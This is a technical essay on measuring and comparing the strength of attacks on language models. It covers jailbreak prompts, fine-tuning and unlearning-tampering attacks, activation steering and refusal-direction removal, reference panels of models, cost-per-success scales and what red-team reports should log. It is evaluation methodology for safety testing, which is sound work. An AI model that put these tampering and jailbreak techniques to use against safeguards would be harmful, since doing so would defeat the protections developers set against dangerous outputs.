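Bits can measure the strength of any kind of attack. If a steering vector raises the success rate on a request from $p_0$ to $p_1$, matching it by selection alone takes at least $p_1/p_0$ samples, or $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits. Going from 0.25% to 90% takes at least 360 samples, or 8.5 bits. If the samples are independent, it takes about 920 samples. The same calculation works for a suffix or a fine-tuned model, as long as the request and the definition of success stay the same. At low success rates, the number of bits is almost the same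 as the shift in log-odds. At high rates it is not very informative, since going from 50% to 100% adds only one bit.

### Which conversions hold

The four counts share a unit, but they describe different flows of information:

| Count | Who or what supplies the bits | Who or what receives them | What they are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess description length | Training examples | The model's weights | How to answer new examples |
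| Leakage per query | The model's reply | The attacker | Something hidden, such as a secret |
| Control over output | The attacker's tokens or activations | The model's output | Which exact tokens come next |
| Selection | The attacker's judgement | The final choice of reply | Which of $N$ replies to keep |

Attacks in different rows can have the same number of bits but differ in strength. The four-example training run had an EDL of 6.1 bits, and choosing the best of 67 replies also supplies up to 6.1 bits. But the training is done once, while selection takes 67 new replies for every request.

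Conversions are safer within a row. Fort's comparison of tokens with activations is reasonable in principle because both attacks aim at the same output, but it requires measuring the precision of the activations and searching equally well for both attacks.

EDL could also cover many-shot jailbreaking, which is one kind of prompt attack. Donoway and colleagues define EDL for supervised fine-tuning, but Alice and Bob could add each answer to the model's prompt instead of training on it. A tester could then compare fine-tuning with many-shot jailbreaking on the same examples in the same order, and report the EDL and final test loss of each. EDL wouldn't extend to a GCG suffix, which contains no examples to learn from.

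Quantities in different rows can usually be related only by an inequality, at best. If an attacker learns from each reply only whether a prompt worked, each reply leaks at most one bit, so an attacker who needs 20 bits to identify a working prompt will need at least about 20 queries. This bound doesn't determine how many bits of output the prompt will control.

No such limit connects the bits an attacker puts into a model with the bits of harmful information that come out. Fine-tuning that supplies only a few bits can make a model write pages of dangerous instructions if the model learned them in pretraining.

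## Calibrating attacks against a shared set of models

A mineral's place on the Mohs scale depends on which of ten reference minerals it can scratch, so nobody has to measure force or depth. Testers can define the strength of an attack in a similar way, by its effect on a fixed panel of models. If attack $j$ raises the success measure on model $i$ by $A_{ij}$ points, and the tester gives that model a weight $w_i$, the attack's strength on the panel is

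$$S_j=\sum_i w_iA_{ij},\qquad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

If 500 steps of prompt search and 4 training steps both add 12 points on average, they are equally strong on this panel. The tester doesn't have to convert training steps into queries, FLOPs or bits. But the number of search steps that matches a training step may be different on another panel.

### Fog, blur and pixel changes

The method comes from research on image classifiers, where testers had a similar problem, because fog, blur and small changes to pixel values have no common unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, each at five levels of severity. They then divided each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity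 $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE). The relative mCE first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images, so it measures how much error the corruptions add.

| | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
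| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |

ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, made far fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption increased its errors by slightly more. Which network is more robust therefore depends on whether the tester subtracts each network's errors on uncorrupted images.

Dividing a network's error on each corruption by a baseline's error makes easy and hard corruptions count more equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich use AlexNet as the baseline and write that any other would do, but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose network X misclassifies 20% of foggy images and 60% of noisy ones, and network Y misclassifies 40% of each. If the baseline misclassifies 40% of foggy images and 80% of noisy ones, X averages 62.5% of the baseline's error and Y averages 75%, so X ranks better. If the baseline's errors are 80% and 40% instead, X averages 87.5% and Y still averages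 75%, so Y ranks better.

Two papers then applied the idea to deliberate attacks, using networks trained to resist them as the reference. In the first, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) recommend testing each attack over a range of sizes. The smallest should leave a network trained against the attack about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images, and the largest should severely reduce accuracy or confuse a person. When they deliberately chose mismatched ranges, two of their five attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results.

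The second paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, turned this into a formula. The adversarial training accuracy, $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon)$, is the best accuracy under attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$ that they could get by training a network against that attack. A low ATA means that even a network prepared for the attack does badly. They chose six sizes for each attack so that the ATAs would be close to those of a standard attack, which limits how far any single pixel value can change. These are the fourth of the six sizes for five attacks:

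| Attack | Size | ATA |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel value | 8 | 66.9% |
| Euclidean length of the whole change | 1,200 | 72.6% |
| Elastic warping of the image | 4 | 75.6% |
| Simulated fog | 2,048 | 68.4% |
| Gabor noise (striped patterns) | 400 | 66.2% |

A fog attack of size 2,048 is thus about as strong as changing every pixel value by up to 8, although the two sizes are on unrelated scales. The match is worse at the largest sizes, where the ATA is 12.9% for the pixel attack and 64.7% for fog.

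They score a model $M$ against an attack by dividing its accuracies by the ATAs:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^6\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^6\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The ATAs add up to 362.8 for the pixel attack and 449.6 for fog. A model whose six accuracies add up to 225 would therefore score 62 against the pixel attack but only 50 against fog, because training can reach higher accuracy against fog.

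Increasing the size of the pixel changes used in training from 4 to 32 raised the score against the pixel attack from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A tester who used only the pixel attack would have concluded that the network trained against larger changes was more robust.

These networks are now of historical interest, and the formula is hard to apply to language models because it requires a strong defence against each attack. The known defences against fine-tuning either fail or badly damage the model. A panel of partly defended models is a more practical reference.

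### Sixty-five language models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues built the largest panel of this kind among the studies discussed here. They took eight checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) from each of eight unlearning methods, and added one public model trained with TAR. All 65 models derive from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers then ran 11 attacks on them:

- five prompt attacks (GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST, PAIR and a prompt written by hand)
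- two activation attacks, one on the input embeddings and one at layer 5
- one weight edit, pruning
- three fine-tuning attacks, two on biology papers (with LoRA and with all weights) and one on harmless Wikipedia text

The result is a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Each entry is the change in accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology test, so all four kinds of attack are measured in the same unit. But the matrix doesn't account for effort, so a long prompt search and a single training step can get the same score.

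Che and colleagues summarize part of the matrix in a table that lists, for four tampering attacks, how often each one beat the prompt attacks and its average strength relative to them. An average of relative strengths can be unstable, as their results for the best checkpoint from each method show. The gains below are in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Gain from best prompt attack | Gain from best tampering attack | Ratio |
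|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 42 | 21 |
| RMU | 8 | 31 | 3.9 |
| RMU + LAT | 7 | 32 | 4.6 |
| RepNoise | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| ELM | 14 | 47 | 3.4 |
| RR | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| TAR | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| PB&J | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Average of the eight | 4.5 | 33.6 | 16.2 |

The average gain is 33.6 points for tampering and 4.5 for prompting, so tampering is about 7.5 times as strong by this measure. Averaging the eight individual ratios instead gives 16.2, but more than half of that comes from RepNoise and PB&J, where prompts gained one point each. Because the published accuracies are rounded to whole points, each of those gains could really be anywhere from almost zero to two points, and the ratio could be half as large or many times larger. Differences in points are therefore more reliable here than ratios.

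The ranking reverses for the original Llama model, which had not unlearned anything. The best prompt attack raised its accuracy by 5 points and the best tampering attack by 1. Fine-tuning had no suppressed knowledge to restore, but a good prompt could still help the model use what it knew. Prompts might therefore look like the stronger attack on this test if it were run on a panel of ordinary models.

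### Why one number isn't enough

To find out how many numbers they needed to describe the matrix, Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which looks for patterns that several attacks share. With three components, it approximates each entry as

$$A_{ij}\approx a_j+\sum_{k=1}^{3}u_{ik}v_{jk}.$$

Here $a_j$ is the average effect of attack $j$, $u_{ik}$ is how strongly model $i$ shows component $k$, and $v_{jk}$ is how much that component matters for attack $j$. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and had varied equally, three components would have explained about 27%. The first component mostly separates the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine.

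In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) takes the small number of components as some evidence that different attacks exploit common mechanisms inside the model. This is possible, but there are simpler explanations. An early checkpoint that has barely started to unlearn has little accuracy to recover, so no attack can gain much on it. A later checkpoint has more to recover, so many attacks can gain more. This difference alone would make the attacks' results rise and fall together.

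The share of variation that three components explain also depends on which attacks are included. The five prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with each other, so their columns contain much of the same information. Adding a sixth similar prompt attack would probably increase that share without revealing anything new about the models. Tampering attacks correlated less with prompt attacks and with each other. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed more from each other than prompt attacks did from activation attacks.

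If a panel needs three components, a single strength score leaves something out. Consider a panel of two models, on which attack A adds 30 and 5 points and attack B adds 10 and 25:

| Weight on model 1 | Weight on model 2 | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 20 | 16 |
| 50% | 50% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 15 | 19 |

Attacks A and B tie when the models are weighted equally, and any other weighting puts one ahead. Suppose unlearning lowered accuracy by 45 points on model 1 and 25 points on model 2, and the tester reports the share of lost accuracy each attack recovers. A then averages $(30/45+5/25)/2=43\%$ and B averages $(10/45+25/25)/2=61\%$. Dividing by the loss gives model 2 more influence, even though the tester never set any weights. Subtracting each model's starting accuracy can't change the order of the attacks in a weighted average, because it lowers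 every attack's average by the same amount.

Che and colleagues weighted each model in proportion to its unlearning score, which is higher for models that lost dangerous knowledge but kept their general ability. They multiplied each model's row by the square root of its score. Because principal component analysis works with squares, RR (score 0.96) counts almost 11 times as much as TAR (0.09). This seems sensible, since few people would deploy a model that can barely write, but it also gives little weight to the defence that responded most differently to fine-tuning.

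In the table of eight models, weighting by the same score changes the averages only slightly. The average gain rises from 4.5 to 5.4 points for the best prompt attack and from 33.6 to 36.6 points for the best tampering attack. Tampering stays far ahead because it gained more on all eight models. The 89% figure and the published correlations are also weighted, and they could change more than these averages do, so anyone who reuses them should recalculate them with equal weights.

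The number of components doesn't show whether attacks rank differently on different models, either. The analysis subtracts each attack's average before finding patterns, which removes most of the information about overall strength. Suppose a third attack, C, adds 35 points on model 1 and 28 on model 2. It beats A and B on both models, so it ranks first however the two models are weighted. One number still can't describe all three attacks, but a tester can use C to set an upper limit on what A and B will achieve.

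### Fine-tuning as an upper bound on prompts

In Che and colleagues' matrix, fine-tuning on biology papers nearly plays the role of attack C. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. This result is more convincing because the comparison favored prompting by including more prompt attacks to choose from.

The bound held less often against a new prompt attack, although this was a single attack and the earlier comparison used the best of five. The UK AI Security Institute had shared the attack with only some of the researchers, who ran it on the same models. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

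The 65 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because eight checkpoints from one training run have a lot in common. Counting methods instead of models leaves about eight independent tests. A bound that failed for 30% of new methods would still pass all eight tests about 6% of the time.

The bound can be very loose. The best tampering attack added 40 points on RR and the best prompt attack added 2, so an evaluator who relied on tampering would greatly overestimate what those prompts could do. A loose bound is acceptable for showing that a model is safe even in the worst case, but it is less useful for choosing between models. Of the six models that kept most of their ability, RMU had the smallest gain from tampering but the second-largest gain from prompts.

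Weaker tampering attacks better predicted which models would be vulnerable to prompts. The success of pruning, both activation attacks, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text correlated with the success of the best prompt attack. Of these, only pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning still correlated clearly with the success of the institute's attack. So a tester might use harmful fine-tuning to estimate an upper limit and a milder attack to estimate which model is closer to it.

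To check whether tampering adds information, Che and colleagues predicted the worst prompt result from other attacks, leaving out all the models from one unlearning method at a time. The best set of three attacks reached an $R^2$ of 0.77 with prompts alone and 0.82 with tampering attacks included. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt result. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test from the institute. After correcting for differences in WMDP-Bio accuracy, only pruning and the Wikipedia fine-tuning still correlated more than weakly with the results.

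There is less evidence on refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of five prompt attacks on every model except the one that already complied. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine models can produce at most eight components, so this finding is weaker than the 89% from 65 models. The researchers found no reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks in this small sample.

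The study also tested Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from Haize Labs. The success of tampering attacks predicted Cascade's success well but usually fell below it, so the bound failed for the strongest prompt attack in the study. One likely reason is that the tampered models received only a single message each. Fine-tuning the model and then running the multi-turn attack on it would give a fairer bound.

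Casper argues that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could support a safety case even for a closed model. This argument holds if fine-tuning elicits at least as much as any prompt can. The results on unlearning support that premise reasonably well for one 8B model. The Cascade result suggests that a developer should test the premise for refusal with the strongest multi-turn prompts available before relying on it.

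### How a panel goes out of date

The same attack can score differently over time because the models people use change. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues ran attacks from different papers under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models had much less effect on modern open ones. Testing on a panel of old models would therefore overstate the threat these attacks pose today.

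A panel can also give a misleading ranking because its models are too small. Some attackers plant a hidden trigger in one language that then works in others. Earlier work reported that triggers transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but Li and colleagues found that this transfer failed completely in the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion parameters. A panel of small models would therefore rank this attack last, even though it might rank near the top on larger models. Che and colleagues used models of only one size and family in their panel, and they note that other models may behave differently.

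Scores from a new panel are not directly comparable with scores from the old one. Testers could run some attacks on both panels to convert between them, but a single conversion factor may not fit every attack. If one attack scores 20 on the old panel and 10 on the new one, while another scores 10 and 8, the conversion factors are 0.5 and 0.8. Publishing the whole matrix is more useful than publishing a converted score, because later readers can drop outdated models or apply their own weights.

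Che and colleagues have released 64 of their models, so anyone can add results for a new attack to the comparison. But attackers can tune their methods to a public set of models. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on their test corruptions for a similar reason. A tester who calibrates attacks this way should keep a few models private and check whether the attacks rank in the same order on them.

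## Choosing a scale and checking that the ranking survives

A tester who has kept good records of several attacks can rank them on any of the scales described so far: cost, log-odds, activation change, strength on a panel, or bits. The rankings won't always agree, and the right one depends on what the tester wants to claim.

### From the claim to the scale

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, including which attackers they consider and what they assume. "Our model is robust to fine-tuning" is too vague to test. "A person with the weights, one rented GPU and a week can't get reliable answers to these 100 requests" specifies the attacker's access and budget and what counts as success, which leaves few reasonable scales for measuring attack strength.

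| Claim | Scale | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The defence will deter a given attacker | Cost per success, in FLOPs, money, hours or target calls | The chosen cost is what limits this attacker |
| Two attacks affect the model in similar ways | Shift in log-odds, or change in activations | A shift of a given size means the same for both attacks |
| Attacks nobody has tried yet won't do worse than this | Strength on a reference panel | New attacks and models resemble those on the panel |
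| The model lacks an ability and isn't just hiding it | Bits learned from training examples | Bit thresholds measured on other tasks apply to this one |

The reported cost of breaking a defence is the cost of the cheapest successful attack anyone has tried, so the true minimum may be lower. A low cost is enough to show that the defence is weak. To show that the defence deters attackers, the tester also has to explain how hard they looked for a cheaper attack.

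After fixing the claim, the tester defines success, including how many tries count and how much of its ability the model must keep. They then choose a main scale and write down any others that would be reasonable for the same claim. They should do all this before seeing the ranking, because with so many scales available, someone can often find one that favours their own attack or defence.

### Four attacks compared

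All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model's log-odds of complying with each request are −5, so it complies 0.7% of the time. An attack has a one-off cost $F$, a cost per request $g$ and a log-odds shift $s$. If the attacker makes $n$ requests and takes one reply to each, then

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{5-s}},\qquad \text{cost per expected success}=\frac{F/n+g}{p}.$$

Costs in the tables are in TFLOPs, and utility loss is in percentage points.

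| Option | One-off cost | Cost per request | Log-odds shift | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt search | 0 | 505 | 4 | 0 |
| Steering | 50 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3,000 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Weight edit | 200 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The formula gives these results:

| Option | Success rate | Cost per success, 1 request | Cost per success, 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
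| Plain request | 0.7% | 747 | 747 |
| Prompt search | 27% | 1,878 | 1,878 |
| Steering | 12% | 461 | 46 |
| Fine-tuning | 88% | 3,412 | 40 |
| Weight edit | 5% | 4,323 | 148 |

Fine-tuning costs $(3{,}000+5)/0.881=3{,}412$ per success if the attacker makes one request, and $(30+5)/0.881=40$ per success if the attacker makes a hundred. It has the largest log-odds shift in both cases, but by cost per success it ranks third of the four attacks for one request and first for a hundred. Steering has the lowest cost per success for a single request, but it is excluded if the tester allows a utility loss of at most two points.

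The plain request, included as a baseline, costs less per success than prompt search, even for a hundred requests. Prompt search would still make sense for an attacker who can get only a few replies from the target, because it needs about 4 replies per success, compared with about 149 for the plain request.

The ranking also changes if the attacker keeps sampling until a particular request succeeds. The expected compute is then $F+g/p$, where $F$ is the one-off compute, $g$ is the compute per try and $p$ is the chance that a try succeeds. This assumes that tries are independent and that the attacker recognises a good answer. Suppose that 500 of prompt search's 505 TFLOPs go to finding the prompt, which the attacker can then reuse. Steering takes 92 TFLOPs, the weight edit 305, prompt search 519, the plain request 747 and fine-tuning 3,006. The weight edit moves from last of the four attacks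 to second because it needs little one-off compute and more tries make up for its poor success rate.

### Recomputing under other scales

Agreement between scales isn't always evidence that a ranking is robust. In the example, all requests start at the same log-odds, so log-odds shift, success rate and bits of selection rise together and must rank the attacks in the same order.

Attacks can rank differently on the two scales when some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests start at log-odds of −5 and half at 0. Attack A adds 4 to the hard half and nothing to the easy half, while attack B adds 1.5 to every request. A has the larger average shift (2 against 1.5), but B has the higher success rate (42% against 38%). The tester would report the average shift for a claim about mechanisms and the success rate for a claim about how many requests are at risk.

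Measuring attacks in energy, time or money instead of FLOPs may not test the ranking much either. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that each is FLOPs multiplied by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so the ranking stays the same. This is true only if the factor is the same for every attack. An attacker might pay a company's API prices for prompts but run fine-tuning on a GPU they already own. In the invented example, prompt search would match fine-tuning's cost at a hundred requests only if it were about 47 times cheaper per TFLOP, so that part of the ranking would survive most differences in price.

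A good check changes one choice that might affect the ranking and keeps the rest fixed. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which ranks language models by how well they resist attacks when they run inside AI agents, checks its ranking by changing the set of attacks. One version used three times as many attacks. Another excluded every attack that had scored above 0.75 on any model, to see whether the ranking depended on a few very strong ones. The overall ranking changed little.

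Timm and colleagues similarly varied the assumptions behind their dollar estimates. Their simulated attacker tests each jailbreak on a few requests before paying for a full test. These are the median costs over five domains for the two models that they broke:

| Requests in the first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,300 | $925 | 3.6 |
| 3 | $285 | $122 | 2.3 |
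| 8 (the default) | $393 | $164 | 2.4 |

Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, so the ranking looks reliable. But the ratio between their costs varies too much to support a claim like "Gemini is 2.4 times as secure". Oddly, the estimated dollar cost fell when Timm and colleagues raised the share of requests on which a jailbreak must work, partly because a stricter threshold takes fewer samples to confirm.

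Their check can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break, because it gives only a lower bound of about $14,200 for each. In biology, all four models have only that lower bound, so random search gives no ranking there. They varied settings within only one cost model for one kind of attack, so a tester comparing kinds of attack also has to try a different scale.

### Finding where the order holds

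In the invented example, "fine-tuning is the strongest attack" is too broad, but it becomes accurate with the right conditions attached. Setting two cost formulas equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of requests at which the order changes:

| Largest utility loss allowed | Lowest cost per success |
|---|---|
| No limit | Steering up to 82 requests, fine-tuning from 83 |
| 2 points | Plain requests up to 4, fine-tuning from 5 |
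| 1 point | Plain requests up to 6, weight edit from 7 |

A real study would have measured curves instead of formulas, and it should publish them in full. For prompts, the horizontal axis might be target calls, but steering and weight edits need curves too. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents a defence against attackers who find the activation directions linked to refusal and remove them. On a defended Llama 3 8B model, success on JailbreakBench depended heavily on how many directions the attacker removed:

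| Directions removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 4% | 16% | 21% | 29% | 39% | 79% |

The undefended model's rate was 80%, so the defence did almost nothing against the largest attack. The paper also gave the attacker up to 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless prompts for finding the refusal direction, but the attacker still could not recover it. Varying only the number of prompts would therefore have made the defence look robust, even though it fails when the attacker removes more directions. Both curves should also show utility, since removing 32 directions may damage the model more than removing one.

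### Comparing several costs without weights

To combine the measures into a single total, the tester has to decide, for example, how many hours of expert time equal one GPU hour. The tester can sometimes avoid this by checking whether one attack dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The dominant attack then ranks higher under any choice of positive weights.

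In the invented example, steering has a lower one-off cost than the weight edit, the same cost per request and a higher success rate, so it dominates the edit on those three measures. If the tester adds utility loss as a fourth, neither dominates the other, because steering lowers the model's utility by six points and the edit lowers it by only one. None of the four attacks dominates another on all four measures, so any complete ranking requires a judgement about which measures matter most.

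Published results sometimes do show dominance. He and colleagues designed a prompt attack called ReCode and compared it with ReNeLLM on JailbreakBench, allowing each 20 target calls per request:

| Target model | ReCode success | ReCode attacker calls | ReNeLLM success | ReNeLLM attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 3.0 | 96% | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 3.0 | 83% | 12.2 |
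| GPT-5 | 85% | 7.2 | 31% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 7.5 | 54% | 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 14.3 | 21% | 26.3 |

ReCode succeeded at least as often on every model and used fewer attacker calls, so nobody has to decide how many attacker calls a percentage point of success is worth. It did not dominate a set of eight handwritten templates, which succeeded less often but needed no attacker calls. (He and colleagues built ReCode from techniques that had done well in their earlier tests, which may have given it an advantage.)

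With more measures, one attack is less likely to dominate another. A tester who includes money, hours, target calls, success and utility may find almost no dominance. They should then publish the measures separately and say which weights would rank each attack first.

### Uncertainty in the conversion

Even on a single scale, a small error in a conversion factor can change the ranking. With a hundred requests, fine-tuning takes 40 TFLOPs and steering takes 46. If steering's log-odds shift were 3.2 instead of 3, steering would take 39 and rank ahead of fine-tuning. Suppose the tester's estimate of that shift has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.5. Then fine-tuning has only about a 63% chance of taking less compute than steering, even if every other number is exact.

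The 3,000 TFLOPs for fine-tuning are uncertain too, since they cover a single successful run. If the attacker needed two runs, compute per success would rise to 74 TFLOPs, well above steering. With 40 runs it would be 1,368 TFLOPs, still less than prompt search but more than plain requests. Even if prompt search always worked, it would need 505 TFLOPs per success, more than single-run fine-tuning. So the tester can be confident that fine-tuning beats prompt search at this volume, but should treat fine-tuning and steering as tied.

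When more factors are uncertain, a tester can draw a value for each from its range, recompute the ranking, repeat this a few thousand times, and count how often each attack ranks above each of the others. Errors that affect every attack equally need a single shared draw each time. For example, if every attack uses the same GPUs, an error in the price of a GPU hour raises or lowers all the costs together and the order stays the same. Drawing a separate price for each attack would make the ranking look less certain than it is.

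The judge's error rates need their own uncertainty ranges. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on slightly older models. It missed 25% of the real successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23% on Grok 4.3, which is close enough not to affect a comparison of those two models much. Comparing domains is riskier, because it missed 33% in biology but only 11% in cyber. The final labels for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so they could not measure the judge's miss rate on those models. Testers therefore have less evidence about whether the judge works on more resistant models.

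### What to log and report

Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. They found that papers often define success rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often leaves out how to compute them.

Recent reporting standards only partly address this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers how companies report benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, is a draft guide to running benchmarks that was open for comment until March 2026. A July guide by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

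Ji and Shea-Blymyer, in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, come closer to what a comparison of attacks needs. They interviewed 17 people who do this work and found agreement that every report should cover the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers elicited, and information that helps fix them. A reader who wants to convert the results to another scale needs more specific records:

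- the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and test date
- every attempt on every request, with its random seed, its output and the judge's verdict, before any averaging
- one-off costs and costs per request, as separate raw counts of tokens, forward and backward passes, replies from each model, GPU hours and expert hours
- failed runs and the search for good settings
- for steering, the layer, direction and magnitude, and for weight changes, the original weights and the difference
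- results for plain requests with the same number of tries
- utility before and after each attack, with the score on each test
- the judge's error rates for each model and kind of attack
- each conversion factor, with its range and source

Raw counts matter because readers usually can't recover them from a converted figure. If a report included only the fact that fine-tuning took 40 TFLOPs per success over a hundred requests, a reader couldn't work out that it would take 3,412 TFLOPs for one request.

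*AdversariaLLM* (2025), an open toolbox for testing attacks, automates part of this. It records queries, time and FLOPs, and separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of sampling replies. This separation is important when comparing Best-of-N, where almost all the effort is sampling, with GCG, where most of it is search. However, the toolbox counts each forward pass as a query, while He and colleagues count each reply as a target call. A report should therefore define its units, even those with familiar names.

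The toolbox also stores every token the model receives, because some chat templates insert the current date, which changes the input from day to day. Such details can have a large effect. Fixing tokenization and related errors raised GCG's measured success by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm, so a gap of that size between two papers could come entirely from their code.

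Full logs of working attacks can be dangerous to publish. Timm and colleagues released a redacted report and offer the complete version to governments, developers and established security researchers. It is usually safe to release the resources each attack used, the verdicts and the utility scores without the prompts, and readers can recompute most rankings from them.

### Signs of a bad comparison

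Several published comparisons changed when someone corrected one choice. Each of these cases suggests something to check in a new report.

| Warning sign | Published case |
|---|---|
| The attacks get different numbers of tries | GE had 392 outputs per request and GCG had one |
| The report gives results at only one budget | TAP led Best-of-N after 5 target calls but trailed it after 100 |
| One attack stands in for all of them | Safety training made Qwen3-4B harder to break with templates but easier with GCG |
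| The report leaves out utility | TAR resisted tampering best of eight unlearning methods, but the model could barely write |
| An average hides the worst attack | Only 2 of the 28 attacks in TAR's original tests used LoRA, which largely broke it |
| Steps appear without batch size or tokens | A 50-step attack on RepNoise used nearly five times the computation of a 250-step one |
| Testers add a constraint but don't let the attacks adapt | PRS fell from 89% to 0% under a text filter, then recovered to 82% |

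A reader can spot some problems without any data. The scale may automatically give one kind of attack a score of zero, as a scale based on weight change does for prompts. A report may call an attack "three times as strong" when its scale can only rank attacks, or call a model unbreakable because a search found no successful attack. It may also give no reason for its choice of scale. In that case, a reader with access to the logs should try at least one other reasonable scale before trusting the ranking.
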